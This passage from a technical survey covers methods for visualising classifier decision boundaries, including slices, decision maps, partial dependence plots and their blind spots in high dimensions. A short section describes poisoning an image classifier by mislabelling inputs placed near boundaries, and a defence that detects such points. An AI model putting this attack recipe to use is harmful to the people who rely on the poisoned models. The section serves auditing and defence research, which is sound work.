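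### How the starting point and directions decide what appears

Suppose the toy classifier had a third input and the score 4(x1² + x2² + x3² − 1), so its boundary was a sphere of radius 1. A slice along the first two inputs shows a circle of radius 1 if x3 is 0, and of radius 0.6 if x3 is 0.8. If x3 is 1.2, the slice misses the sphere and the whole picture is the colour of class 1. All three pictures are correct, and a slice can miss a failure region in the same way.

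The choice of slice directions matters even more when a model has many inputs. For a linear score f with gradient w, the distance from x0 to the boundary along a unit vector u is |f(x0)| / |w·u|. This distance is shortest along w. In a random direction, |w·u| is typically about ‖w‖/√n, where n is the number of inputs, so the boundary is about √n times as far away as it is along w. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 input numbers, it is about 55 times as far away.

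### Church-window plots

Church-window plots, named for their resemblance to stained glass, use a sensitive direction and a less sensitive one as their axes. *DeepAdversaries* (2021) describes the usual design, which it traces to David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow. A test image is at the centre. The horizontal axis is an adversarial direction, in which an attack found a small change that alters the predicted class, and the vertical axis is perpendicular to it. White marks the correct class and other colours mark wrong ones.

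*Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016) presented maps of this kind from work with Warde-Farley and Nicolas Papernot. Notes on a lecture of the same title describe a sheet of windows for CIFAR-10 images, with the direction of the fast gradient sign method running from left to right. The right-hand sides of the windows had colours that marked wrong classes. When random noise replaced this direction, all but one of the displayed images kept their correct class.

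A slice can look very different depending on its second axis. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019) drew four slices through the same image with the same horizontal axis. The boundary was far from the image along a random vertical axis but close to it along vertical axes taken from three attacks. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) drew each adversarial direction four times, with a different random perpendicular axis each time, so readers can see how much the second axis matters.

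Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether it takes an oddly shaped boundary to explain why such small changes succeed. If the boundary is flat, the error rate under random noise fixes its distance d from the image:

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input number, μ is the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the boundary is 0.23 from the image, although a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 photograph is 5.5 away.

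They compared this prediction with slices through a clean image and two misclassified copies of it, one with added noise and one made by an attack. In one slice of an ImageNet classifier, both copies were in the same connected error region, behind a nearly straight boundary. The attacked copy was 0.189 from the clean image, and the predicted distance was 0.246. But a different attack found an error outside the slice at a distance of 0.024, about an eighth as far. Other slices had more complicated boundaries.

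The axes can also represent two kinds of damage to an image. *DeepAdversaries* studied a classifier of galaxy images, using one axis for a change to a single pixel, such as a faulty detector might cause, and the other for an increase in observational noise. The pixel change made the network classify one spiral galaxy as elliptical, and the noise made it classify the same galaxy as a merger. The slices pass through the space of 256 numbers that the network computes after its last convolutional layer, so a point on a slice may not correspond to any image. Each axis also runs from −1 to 1 regardless of the size of the change, which makes slices for different images hard to compare.

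Images can have many adversarial directions, and a window shows at most two of them. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) therefore samples whole subspaces of such directions. For one test image, it drew 100 samples in a 50-dimensional subspace and computed their mean distance to the boundary. Across ten random seeds, this mean averaged 0.0933 with a standard deviation of 0.0007. The estimate is reliable for that image, but it doesn't provide a picture of the boundary.

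### Planes through three real images

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, fit the plane to real images instead of an attack. For three images A, B and C, the slice has

x0 = A, u = B − A, v = (C − A) − t·u, where t = (C − A)·u / (u·u).

Subtracting t·u makes v perpendicular to u. Image A is then at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (t, 1), and the picture extends slightly beyond them. The point at (a, b) is a weighted sum of the three images, with weights 1 − a − b + bt for A, a − bt for B and b for C, which add up to 1.

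The team trained several types of network on CIFAR-10, each more than once, with different random starting weights. On a flat slice through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, networks of the same type produced similar class regions in each run. A vision transformer (ViT) and a network called MLPMixer consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked.

To measure this similarity, they calculated the share of points on a plane where two networks predict the same class, and averaged it over 500 planes with 2,500 points each. This score is the rate of agreement, although they compared it to "intersection over union". The table shows the agreement between runs of the same network under three training procedures. SAM is added to SGD, the standard procedure, to favour weights that can change slightly with little effect on the training error.

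| Network | Agreement, Adam | Agreement, SGD | Agreement, SGD with SAM | Test accuracy, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| MLPMixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |
| ViT | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |

Two ResNet-18 runs that are each right on 95.3% of test images must agree on at least 90.6% of them. On the planes they agreed on only 83.7% of points, so they disagree more there than on the test set. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) measures disagreement between training runs only at data points, so its measure would not detect the extra disagreement on the planes.

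### Blends that resemble no real image

The main weakness of these planes is that most of their points resemble no real input. The middle of the triangle between the three images is an equal blend of the airplane, frog and bird. If t is 0.5 and both axes run from −0.1 to 1.1, the triangle fills only 35% of the picture. Everywhere else, at least one image has a negative weight. For example, the point (1, 1) is C plus half of B minus half of A. Nobody can say what the right class is at such points, so an auditor can't count an unexpected colour there as an error.

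Somepalli and colleagues chose planes through three real images because the model's output varied even less on planes farther from the data. When they shuffled the pixels of the three images, the plots were almost uniform. They also proved that a network with n inputs is nearly constant over most of its input space if its output changes by at most L/√n per unit of distance, for some modest L.

Ordinary networks may not meet that condition. Ford and colleagues found a misclassified image at a distance of 0.159 from a CIFAR-10 photograph. If confidence in the correct class fell from 0.9 to 0.5 over that distance, L would have to be at least 139, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything useful. The uniform pictures are therefore better evidence than the proof.

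A model's behaviour on the blends can show how stable training is, even though the blends have no right answers. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 at different widths (the standard is 64), once with clean labels and once with 20% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. For each network, they counted the connected regions of a single class on a plane and averaged the count over 1,000 planes.

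With wrong labels, the number of regions and the test error both peaked near width 10, and agreement between runs fell sharply. With clean labels, the test error had no such peak, but the planes still showed an instability around width 7, where the number of regions rose and agreement dipped.

But stable behaviour can still be wrong. In the widest networks, mislabelled training images were in the middle of smooth regions of the wrong class, so a slice around one would show no irregularities. Even for these images, the distance to the boundary in random directions grew as width increased beyond 10. Measuring stability also requires several training runs, which an auditor with access to only one deployed model can't perform.

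### Exact boundaries with SplineCam

These pictures miss anything that falls between their grid points. If the 2,500 points form an even 50 by 50 grid over the range from −0.1 to 1.1, neighbouring columns are 0.0245 apart. A vertical strip of another class that is 0.01 wide would then fall between two columns in 59% of possible positions. A network needs only three ReLU units to create such a strip. A grid can also make two separate regions look connected, or make one region with a narrow neck look like two, and either error would distort the region count.

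Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, compute the boundary on a slice without sampling. Their method works for networks built from piecewise-linear parts, such as the ReLU networks in Hein and colleagues' proof, which are linear within each of many flat-sided regions. It has four steps:

1. Choose a polygon on the slice. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off where its weighted sum is zero, which is a straight line on the slice. These lines cut the polygon into pieces.
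2. Within one piece, every first-layer unit keeps its state, so the weighted sums of the second layer are linear in a and b. Their zero lines cut the piece further.
3. Repeat this for each later layer.
4. In each final piece the output score is linear. For a classifier with two classes, the boundary there is the line where the score is zero.

For example, a network's score on the slice might be max(0, a) + max(0, b) − 1. The lines a = 0 and b = 0 divide the slice into four pieces, in which the score is a + b − 1, a − 1, b − 1 or −1. The boundary runs up the line a = 1 to the point (1, 0), diagonally to (0, 1) and then left along b = 1. The piece where both a and b are negative contains no boundary.

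The score's gradient is constant within each piece, so a gradient field on the slice can't contain more different arrows than there are pieces. For handwritten digits, a fully connected network divided one slice into 318 pieces, and a convolutional network with slightly fewer weights divided it into 8,814. A field of 400 arrows would miss most of the convolutional network's pieces.

The method also lets an auditor generate inputs exactly on the boundary and inspect them. For clothing images, the inputs on the boundary between tops and trousers were ambiguous blends, as they should be. Some inputs on the boundary between the digits two and three clearly looked like threes, which suggests that the network's boundary is in the wrong place. People can interpret these inputs because blends of digits often still look like digits. Boundary inputs on planes through photographs are also weighted sums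 of images, but a person may not be able to judge them.

SplineCam took 134 seconds to find 132,000 pieces for a network with one layer of 1,000 units, and about seven minutes to find 1,000 pieces for VGG16, which has 138 million weights. It needs access to the weights, so black-box access isn't enough. In the experiments with VGG networks, Humayun and colleagues replaced max-pooling layers with averaging for simplicity. The pictures are exact for the modified networks, and an auditor who made a similar change would have to check that it didn't alter the behaviour under investigation.

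SplineCam doesn't apply directly to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because their attention layers multiply quantities that each depend on the input. Text is also hard to slice because the point halfway between two prompts isn't a prompt. Garnelo and Czarnecki's maps of Claude Opus 4.6 avoid this problem by writing the two coordinates as numbers into an otherwise fixed prompt, and this prompt takes the place of x0.

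### Averages over the other inputs

For models of tabular data, a common alternative is the partial dependence plot. A slice fixes the inputs it doesn't display, while a partial dependence plot averages over them:

PD(x1) = (1/N) Σ f(x1, r_i),

where r_i stands for all inputs of case i except x1. For each value of x1, the auditor inserts that value into all N cases, runs the model on them and averages the outputs.

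The average in a partial dependence plot can completely hide an input's effect. Suppose f = x1·x2, and x2 is equally often +1 and −1. At x1 = 2, half of the cases give 2 and the other half give −2, so the average is 0. The same happens at every other value of x1, so the plot is a flat line. But the slices at x2 = +1 and x2 = −1 have slopes of +1 and −1. A reader of the plot would conclude that x1 doesn't matter, although it affects the output in every case.

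Individual conditional expectation curves avoid this by drawing one curve per case instead of averaging. For x1·x2 they form two crossing lines, and the partial dependence plot is their average. Zhang and Apley (2023), in *Interpretable Architecture Neural Networks for Function Visualization*, give a similar example from physics. The height of a wave is its amplitude multiplied by a sine that depends on three other inputs. The individual curves for amplitude are straight lines, some rising and some falling, which the average hides.

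Curves for 1,000 cases at 20 values of x1 take 20,000 queries, and that many curves are hard to read. Colouring them by another input helps if the auditor knows which input to choose. In Baehrens and colleagues' study of mutagenic chemicals, for example, the unusual effect of epoxides would have stood out only if steroids had their own colour. Zhang and Apley automate this choice by training a network to compress all the other inputs into one number h, and then plot the output over x1 and h. For x1·x2, h could be x2. In the wave example, the compressed model explained 99.8% of the variation when amplitude was the displayed input. It did worse for the other three inputs, and they advise caution with those plots.

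Partial dependence plots and individual curves can combine input values that never occur together. An adult smoker's curve over age may extend down to age six, though O'Connell and colleagues found no six-year-old smokers in their data. Accumulated local effects plots reduce this problem. They measure how the output changes when x1 moves slightly from its actual value in each case, average those changes among cases with similar x1, and add up the averages. These plots are also flat for x1·x2, because the positive and negative changes cancel.

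O'Connell and colleagues' software instead shows which observations lie near a slice. For f = x1·x2, fixing x2 at its average of 0, a natural default, gives another flat line. The software would show no observations on that slice, because x2 is never 0, whereas a slice at x2 = +1 would contain half of the data. But with dozens of inputs, few observations may lie near any given flat slice, which is one reason to fit a curved surface to the data instead.

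## Maps made by projecting data to two dimensions and back

Most points on a flat slice resemble no real input. A decision map instead uses an inverse projection to match each pixel to a point on a curved surface in input space, and colours the pixel by the classifier's output at that point. The surface is meant to stay closer to the data, but it is still only two-dimensional, a limitation that Wang and Telea have studied.

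### From data to plane and back

Wang (2025), in *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models*, describes the general procedure:

1. Train a classifier f, or take the one under audit.
2. Place each data point x on a plane with a projection P.
3. Fit an inverse projection s, so that s(P(x)) is close to x for these points.
4. Lay a grid of pixels over the plane.
5. Compute the full input s(p) for every pixel p.
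6. Run the classifier on s(p) and colour the pixel by the predicted class. Many maps also show confidence as brightness.

The projection determines how the data are arranged. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the two perpendicular directions in which the data vary most, and its exact inverse maps the plane onto a flat slice of input space through the average input. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep close neighbours together, and may distort longer distances as a result. t-SNE returns positions only for the points it was given, so the rest of the plane has no corresponding inputs until someone fits an inverse map from the plane to input space.

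NNInv fits s with a neural network that takes the two coordinates of a map pixel and outputs a full input. In *UnProjection*, Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues (2021) trained it to minimise the average absolute difference between x and s(P(x)). They tried 1,536 configurations, and fairly small networks did well. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the best configuration was off by an average of 0.062 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The rebuilt digits were recognisable but blurrier than the originals. Over 784 pixels, that error is a straight-line distance of at least 1.7, which could move an image across a nearby boundary.

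Three methods build the two mappings in different ways.

| Method | Projection P | Inverse projection s | Information used besides the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBM with NNInv | any, often t-SNE or UMAP | a network fitted afterwards | none |
| SDBM | encoder of an autoencoder | decoder of the same autoencoder | class labels, or labels from a clustering algorithm |
| DeepView | UMAP with a modified distance | UMAP with input and output swapped | the classifier's output |

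DBM (Decision Boundary Maps) lets the user choose the projection. SDBM, the supervised version, trains its encoder and decoder together to rebuild each input and predict its label. Its zones tend to be smoother, but the user can't choose the projection. Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues (2022) report that SDBM draws a million-pixel map in a few seconds, where DBM needs minutes. DeepView treats two inputs as close if they have similar features and the classifier responds to them similarly, so neat class regions in its maps are partly a result of the method. The computation it needs also grows with the square of the number of data points.

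The axes of a decision map have no units, unlike the camera angles of a semantic map. Wang therefore draws an extra map for each input, colouring every pixel by that input's value in s(p) and overlaying the decision boundaries. His classifier identifies the type of ore deposit from trace elements in the mineral pyrite. In the nickel map, the band above 1,000 parts per million matched the zone for nickel-copper-platinum ores, so high nickel was a strong sign of that class. With dozens of inputs there are too many maps to study, so Wang suggests ranking the inputs by importance first.

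### How well a map matches its classifier

The colour at a data point's position isn't necessarily the classifier's answer for that point. The map shows f(s(P(x))), and s(P(x)) is only an approximation of x. Wang, Machado dos Reis and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, tested DBM, SDBM and DeepView with several measures of this problem:

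- **Map accuracy** is the share of data points for which f(s(P(x))) is the correct class.
- **Data consistency** is the share for which f(s(P(x))) = f(x).
- **Map consistency** is the share of pixels for which f(s(P(s(p)))) = f(s(p)), so it also covers places without data.
- **Class stability** measures how many such round trips, up to ten, a pixel can make before its class changes.

For an audit, data consistency is more useful than map accuracy. If the classifier gets x wrong but s(P(x)) falls on the correct side of the boundary, the map does not show the error. This raises map accuracy but lowers data consistency.

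Wang's pyrite study shows how misleading a good score can be. On the test set, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.91, and its SDBM map had a map accuracy of 0.88 and a data consistency of 0.90. Wang then applied the classifier and the map to 110 samples from a gold deposit that was not in the training data.

| Deposit type | Samples, according to the classifier | Samples, according to the map |
|---|---|---|
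| Orogenic | 74 | 72 |
| Carlin | 32 | 13 |
| Barren sedimentary | 0 | 21 |
| Porphyry | 2 | 2 |
| Volcanic massive sulphide | 2 | 2 |

The classifier labelled none of the samples as barren sedimentary rock, but 21 of them lie in that zone of the map. Counts within each of the three pyrite groups in the study show that the classifier's labels and the map's zones differ for at least 26 samples, or 24%, compared with 10% on the test set. Wang notes that many samples lay close to several boundaries, where a small error in s(P(x)) can change the class. An auditor can show these mismatches by running the classifier on each real data point and marking those whose predicted class differs from the map colour beneath them.

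The 2023 comparison used five data sets: artificial clusters, motion-sensor recordings, handwritten digits, clothing images and news articles. They had between 100 and 5,000 inputs, and the largest training sets had 5,000 cases. Wang and colleagues found that no method was consistently best. DeepView made very high-quality maps but took hours to produce one of 250 by 250 pixels, while the other methods took about 10 seconds. These times are much longer than Oliveira and colleagues' figures for SDBM suggest, perhaps because the studies used different hardware or because only one included the time needed to fit the mappings.

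Wang and colleagues turned their results into a guide for choosing a method. Users who already have a preferred projection need DBM, since only DBM accepts one. DeepView is unsuitable if smoothness matters, or if the data set is large and speed matters. Users can then choose between the remaining methods using the measures above. Some of these measures require projecting new points, so they aren't available for t-SNE.

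### "Gradient maps" and islands of colour

In this literature, a "gradient map" doesn't show the gradient of the classifier. It shows how fast the inverse projection changes from one pixel to the next:

G(p) = √(‖∂s/∂p1‖² + ‖∂s/∂p2‖²).

Each value in a gradient map is the overall size of the Jacobian J(p), which also appears in the formula for arrows on a picture. This size doesn't depend on the classifier f, so two classifiers with the same inverse projection have identical gradient maps. A high value means that neighbouring pixels stand for very different inputs.

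Suppose s(p) moves by 0.05 between most neighbouring pixels but by 3 between two columns. No pixel represents the inputs in that gap. If the colour changes between the two columns, the boundary could be anywhere in the gap, and the classifier's output could change several times within it. Such seams are sometimes unavoidable. A projection has to tear the surface of a sphere to lay it flat, and Espadoto and colleagues' gradient map of a sphere was bright along the tears.

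A small island of one colour inside another class's zone may therefore mean that the classifier gives a different answer for a small group of inputs, which would be a failure region if that answer is wrong. It may instead appear because the inverse projection produced an odd input at those pixels, perhaps next to a seam, that the classifier handles reasonably. Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019), in *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, read islands as signs of misclassification but treat small ones as artefacts of the map to filter out.

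Filtering makes a map easier to read, but in an audit it could remove the regions the auditor is looking for. It is safer to keep the islands and check each one. If real data points lie on an island, the auditor can run the classifier on them to see whether it gives them the same label as the map. If there are none, the auditor can inspect the inputs s(p) and look up G(p). An island that disappears under another projection may be an artefact, or the new map may not pass through that part of input space.

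### Projecting Shapley values instead of inputs

Sometimes almost all the islands in a map are artefacts. In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) trained a network on SVHN, a collection of almost 100,000 colour photographs of house numbers. The network classified 95.3% of test images correctly, but an ordinary decision map of it broke up into many tiny zones, and only 25.3% of data points fell on the colour of the class the network predicted for them. A reader of that map would have suspected that the network was badly trained.

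Their explanation is that t-SNE groups photographs that look alike, while the network ignores many visible differences. A white two on blue and a black two on yellow are far apart as lists of pixel values but belong to the same class. ShapDBM therefore arranges the data by how the network uses each image. A Shapley value measures how much one input number contributes to a prediction. It is the average change in the output when that number is added to different subsets of the others. The method has three steps:

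1. Estimate a Shapley value for every input number of every image.
2. Project these lists of values, instead of the images, onto the plane.
3. Fit NNInv from the plane to the original images, then classify and colour the pixels as usual.

The table gives what Watkin and colleagues call map accuracy. They compare the colours with predicted labels, so map accuracy corresponds to data consistency in the 2023 comparison.

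| Data set | Classifier accuracy | Map accuracy, projected inputs | Map accuracy, projected Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

ShapDBM was much better on SVHN and somewhat worse on the other two datasets. The team used CIFAR-4, a subset with four of CIFAR-10's ten classes, because their first maps of all ten were less than 20% accurate. Even with four classes, fewer than one in five airplanes had the right colour on either map. The CIFAR-4 zones made with Shapley values looked tidier, but more than half of the data points were in the wrong zone, so a tidy map isn't necessarily faithful.

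The images s(p) also became less realistic. On SVHN they had muted colours, and on CIFAR-4 neither method's images resembled the originals. Watkin and colleagues argue that this isn't a problem, because a decision map should capture the classifier's behaviour rather than the data, and inputs farther from the data help show that behaviour. This is reasonable for studying the classifier as a function, but an auditor who wants to know whether it fails in practice needs inputs that could occur there.

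Shapley values may also hide errors. If the network mistakes a three for an eight, the Shapley values explain why it predicted "eight", so the image could end up among the eights, where its position would look normal. DeepView has the same weakness because its distances also depend on the classifier's output. Marking misclassified points on the map would make these errors visible.

The SVHN map did lead to an improvement. The digits three and seven each had several separate zones, and inspection showed that these separated bright digits on dark backgrounds from dark digits on bright ones. The team then trained a network with a filter that kept only the edges in images of threes and sevens. Accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.65 in an earlier study that filtered all classes. However, filtering only the threes and sevens among the test images would give away part of the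 answer. To help in practice, the filter would have to work without labels, which a deployed classifier doesn't have.

Computing the Shapley values took about 21 hours for SVHN, but a subset of 10,000 images took about three hours and gave a map accuracy of 86.2%. The estimation method was designed for neural networks and uses their internals, so an auditor who can only query the model would need a slower alternative.

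### Five questions about a decision map

Machado and colleagues keep the decision map unchanged and add other maps of the same pixels to show where it is misleading. They call the result differentiable decision boundary maps because most of the added maps rely on derivatives of the classifier or the inverse projection. They use each map to answer one of five questions.

| Question | View | Value at pixel p |
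|---|---|---|
| Where is confidence misleading? | Distance to the boundary | Smallest change to s(p) that alters the predicted class, estimated with DeepFool |
| Where does the model lack support? | Distance to training data | Distance from s(p) to the nearest training input, either of any class or of the predicted class |
| Where does the map distort distances? | Space expansion | G(p), computed from exact derivatives |
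| Where is training sensitive? | Sensitivity for class c | Length of the input gradient of the score for class c at s(p) |
| Why is confidence high or low? | Class variability | How fast the scores of all classes change as p moves |

The main example is a neural network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits, with t-SNE as the projection and NNInv as its inverse. Confidence was near 1 everywhere on the map except in narrow bands along the boundaries. The distance to the boundary, however, varied widely within each zone, and some whole regions of high confidence were close to a boundary in input space. Many pixels in these regions were far from any boundary on the map, because the nearest boundary in input space lay in a direction that the map doesn't show.

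The team tested whether these regions were fragile. They picked ten pixels in one of them, generated the inputs s(p), mislabelled them, added them to the 5,000 training images, an increase of only 0.2%, and retrained the network. The zone of the nines expanded until it separated two other zones. Doing the same in another such region made the zone of the zeros wrap around and join the mislabelled points.

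Retraining alone can also move boundaries, as Somepalli and colleagues' comparison of training runs shows, so the experiment needs a control, which a later test partly provides. Ten mislabelled points in a region of high sensitivity visibly changed the map, while 100 in a region of low sensitivity barely changed it. Retraining alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the large changes. But the team judged the maps by eye rather than counting changed pixels, and showed only a few chosen regions.

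The sensitivity view uses gradients of single class scores, so Srinivas and Fleuret's objection applies to it. Two networks that behave identically could have different sensitivity maps. For the digit classifier, the score for "one" changed quickly only inside the zone of the ones, while the score for "four" changed quickly across much of the map. Machado and colleagues conclude that mislabelled examples could easily lead this network to classify other digits as fours. Using differences between scores would give that conclusion stronger support.

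The two views of training data complement each other. In the zone of the ones, every pixel represented an input close to the training data, even at the edge of the map, where no training image had been projected. Ones vary little in shape, so they are easy to reconstruct. But at the border between the twos and the sixes, inputs that the network classified as twos were far from any real two, which the confidence map did not show.

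Class variability shows changes too small to alter the prediction. Neighbouring pixels produced visibly different digits where it was high and almost identical ones where it was low. Machado and colleagues interpret high variability with high confidence as a sign that the classifier has learned the right class despite considerable variation in the data. That goes too far, because neither measure uses the correct answers and a classifier can also be confident and wrong about varied inputs.

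These views are practical to compute. The team ran DeepFool on thousands of inputs at once and produced a 300 by 300 pixel distance map in less than a second. But DeepFool and both views based on class scores need gradients from the classifier. Poor projections still lead to poor maps, and the team has not yet run a controlled study of whether the views help engineers find problems.

### Using the map to attack a model and to defend it

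Machado and colleagues also tried the maps on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. The classifier was a small network trained on 5,000 images from a version of CIFAR-10 without duplicates. Its inputs were 4,096 features that another network had computed from each image. The attacker chose pixels close to a decision boundary, generated s(p) for each pixel and labelled every s(p) as class 0.

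| | Clean data | 2% poisoned points added | 5% poisoned points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over all classes | 87.7% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy for class 0 | 83.1% | 79.4% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy for class 2 | 90.0% | 86.8% | 84.1% |

The attack reduced overall accuracy slightly, by 1.3 and 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy for class 0 fell with the smaller attack and rose with the larger one. The team suggests that some poisoned points really resembled class 0 and that random variation in training also contributed. If random variation can move the accuracy of one class by several points, a single result per attack size is weak evidence for an effect of 2 points. The team also didn't test the effect of adding the same number of mislabelled points from elsewhere, so it isn't clear how much the boundary map helped the attacker. Another obstacle for a real attacker is that the poisoned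 points are lists of features, not photographs.

A defender can use the same map to examine new training data before accepting them. This requires placing new points on an existing map, which t-SNE can't do. For a new input x, the team searches for the position z that minimises

‖s(z) − x‖².

The search starts from ten candidate positions, improves each one for up to 50 steps and keeps the best. It takes about 0.3 seconds for 100 points. When the defender placed the poisoned points on the map, all but a few appeared suspiciously close to boundaries, and the distance view showed that those few were close too.

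This test was easy, because the attacker had created the points with the same inverse projection that the defender used. An attacker who mislabelled typical images far from any boundary would not produce this pattern. Harmless new data may also lie near a boundary if a company deliberately collects ambiguous cases to improve its model. Auditors can also use the search to place any new failure on the map. If ‖s(z) − x‖ remains large, the map contains nothing similar to that failure.

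### Maps of agreement between classifiers

The same inverse projection can serve several classifiers. Espadoto and colleagues trained one group to distinguish the digits one and seven, and another to distinguish handbags from shirts. The groups contained very different models, including logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests. (The paper gives their number as nine but lists ten.) Each pixel was red or blue according to the majority vote, with a stronger colour where more classifiers agreed, or white if the vote was evenly split.

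The distance between clusters was a poor guide to how clearly the classifiers separated the ones from the sevens. UMAP placed the two classes in widely separated clusters, but the classifiers disagreed across the gap between them. On the t-SNE map, where the gap was narrow, they agreed about a sharp boundary. A reader who saw only the scatterplots would probably conclude, wrongly, that UMAP had made the classes easier to separate.

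The inputs in a wide gap may be blends of a one and a seven with no right answer, so an auditor should look at s(p) before treating the disagreement as a weakness. Votes also leave out confidence, so ten classifiers that each give "one" a probability of 0.51 produce the same strong colour as ten that are certain.

An auditor with only black-box access could train such a group on similar data and compare it with the deployed model. Pixels where the group agrees but the deployed model gives a different answer would be good places to look for failures. The comparison would not reveal regions where the group and the deployed model all make the same mistake.

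### Faster maps and the small regions they can miss

Computing every pixel is slow, and for an auditor with a limited number of queries it may be impossible. FastDBM classifies only some of the pixels. Wang, Grosu and Telea (2025), in *Computing Fast and Accurate Maps for Explaining Classification Models*, describe its best version as follows:

1. Divide the picture into B by B square blocks, with B = 32 as the recommended value.
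2. Classify the central pixel of each block.
3. If the blocks above, below, left and right have the same class, give that class to the whole block.
4. Otherwise, split the block into four and repeat, down to single pixels if necessary.

FastDBM first splits large blocks that have many differing neighbours, so it quickly concentrates on the boundaries. Suppose a map of 256 by 256 pixels has a single straight boundary down the middle. With B = 32, FastDBM classifies 1,024 pixels at the start and another 1,792 while it splits the blocks along the boundary. The total is 2,816 queries instead of 65,536, just within the 3,000 that Goyal, Cen and Ho allowed their simulated auditors.

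The method was about five times as fast as computing every pixel, but it saved only 15% with one combination of mappings that produced very irregular boundaries, because it had to split blocks almost everywhere. The paper's abstract gives the computing time as proportional to (log n)² for a map n pixels wide, but the measured times grew roughly in proportion to n. This is expected, because a boundary across the map passes through at least n pixels and the method has to resolve them all.

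With B = 8, the fast map of a digit classifier differed from the full map in 8 of 65,536 pixels, or 0.012% (the paper's figure gives 0.001%). Tests with six types of classifier on three data sets also produced nearly identical maps, even for decision trees, whose maps contain many small zones. Map consistency changed by less than 0.01 in every case. A variant of the method computes maps of continuous quantities, such as G(p) or the distance to the boundary, up to ten times faster. It splits a block if the values in and around it differ by more than a threshold.

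These results depend on an assumption that Wang, Grosu and Telea state openly, which is that zones are thicker than a block. Otherwise, a small island can lie between the central pixels, and the method will paint over it. For a square island k pixels wide in a large uniform zone, with blocks d pixels wide and k smaller than d, the chance that it contains a central pixel is

(k/d)².

On a map of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels with B = 32, each block is 62.5 pixels wide. An island 20 pixels wide has a 10% chance of being found. Missing it adds 400 wrong pixels out of 4 million, an error of 0.01%, which is about the same as the error in the digit test. Because the measured error is an average over pixels, it can hide a whole failure region, just as an accuracy score can.

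The method is most likely to miss islands far from any boundary. It splits the blocks near a boundary anyway, so it will probably find an island there, which may explain why the busy maps of decision trees came out so well. But nothing triggers a search deep inside a confident zone, so the method could miss a pocket of failure there, like the semantic traps in Hamdi and Ghanem's maps.

An auditor can choose B based on the size of the smallest region that matters. A square island at least as wide as a block always contains a central pixel, so B = 100 would find every square island 20 pixels wide on the large map. This raises the number of initial queries from 1,024 to 10,000, still a small fraction of 4 million.

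## What a two-dimensional picture misses in many dimensions

A finer grid can reveal smaller islands on a decision map, but not a failure region that the map doesn't pass through. A two-dimensional picture of a model with hundreds of inputs can also leave out most of the gradient or make a nearby boundary look distant. Simple calculations show how large each effect is.

### How rarely a slice meets a failure region

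Suppose a model has n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and fails whenever all of them are above 0.5. This failure region spans half the range of every input but fills only 2^−n of the space. An axis-aligned slice varies two inputs and holds the others fixed. If the auditor fixes the others at random, the slice meets the failure region with probability 2^−(n−2), because all n − 2 fixed inputs must be above 0.5.

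| Inputs | Share of the space that fails | Chance that a slice meets the region | Slices needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 256 | 766 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 262,144 | about 785,000 |

Random sampling is much more likely than a slice to hit such a region. With ten input dimensions, a slice of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 queries, and 255 of every 256 slices contain no failures. If the auditor instead draws 10,000 points at random from the whole space, about ten of them will be in the region, and the chance of missing it is below 0.01%. But the auditor needs to know the correct answers to recognise those failures, and ten scattered points reveal little about the region's shape, whereas a slice that meets the region shows it as a solid quarter of the picture.

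The chance that a slice meets a failure region depends on how many inputs determine the failure, which may be far fewer than the model has. If only three of the ten inputs have to be in the upper half of their ranges, the region fills an eighth of the space, and a slice along two of those three meets it half the time. A slice along two irrelevant inputs meets it one time in eight, and when it does, the failure fills the whole picture, so there is no edge to attract attention.

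### How much of a gradient fits in a plane

The squared components of a gradient along n perpendicular directions add up to its squared length, so a random direction accounts for 1/n of the squared length on average, and a random plane for 2/n. For a 28 by 28 image, with 784 inputs, the plane's share is 0.26%. The square root of that share is about 5%, which is the length of a typical arrow in the picture relative to the full gradient. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, with 3,072 inputs, the plane accounts for 0.065% of the squared length, and a typical arrow has 2.6% of the full length.

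An auditor should therefore expect short arrows throughout a picture of a random plane, even if the model is very sensitive. With access to gradients, the auditor can compute the full gradient at each point and colour the arrow by the share of the gradient that lies in the plane. With black-box access, checking a few points is still practical, at 785 queries per point for a 28 by 28 image.

### Boundaries just outside the picture

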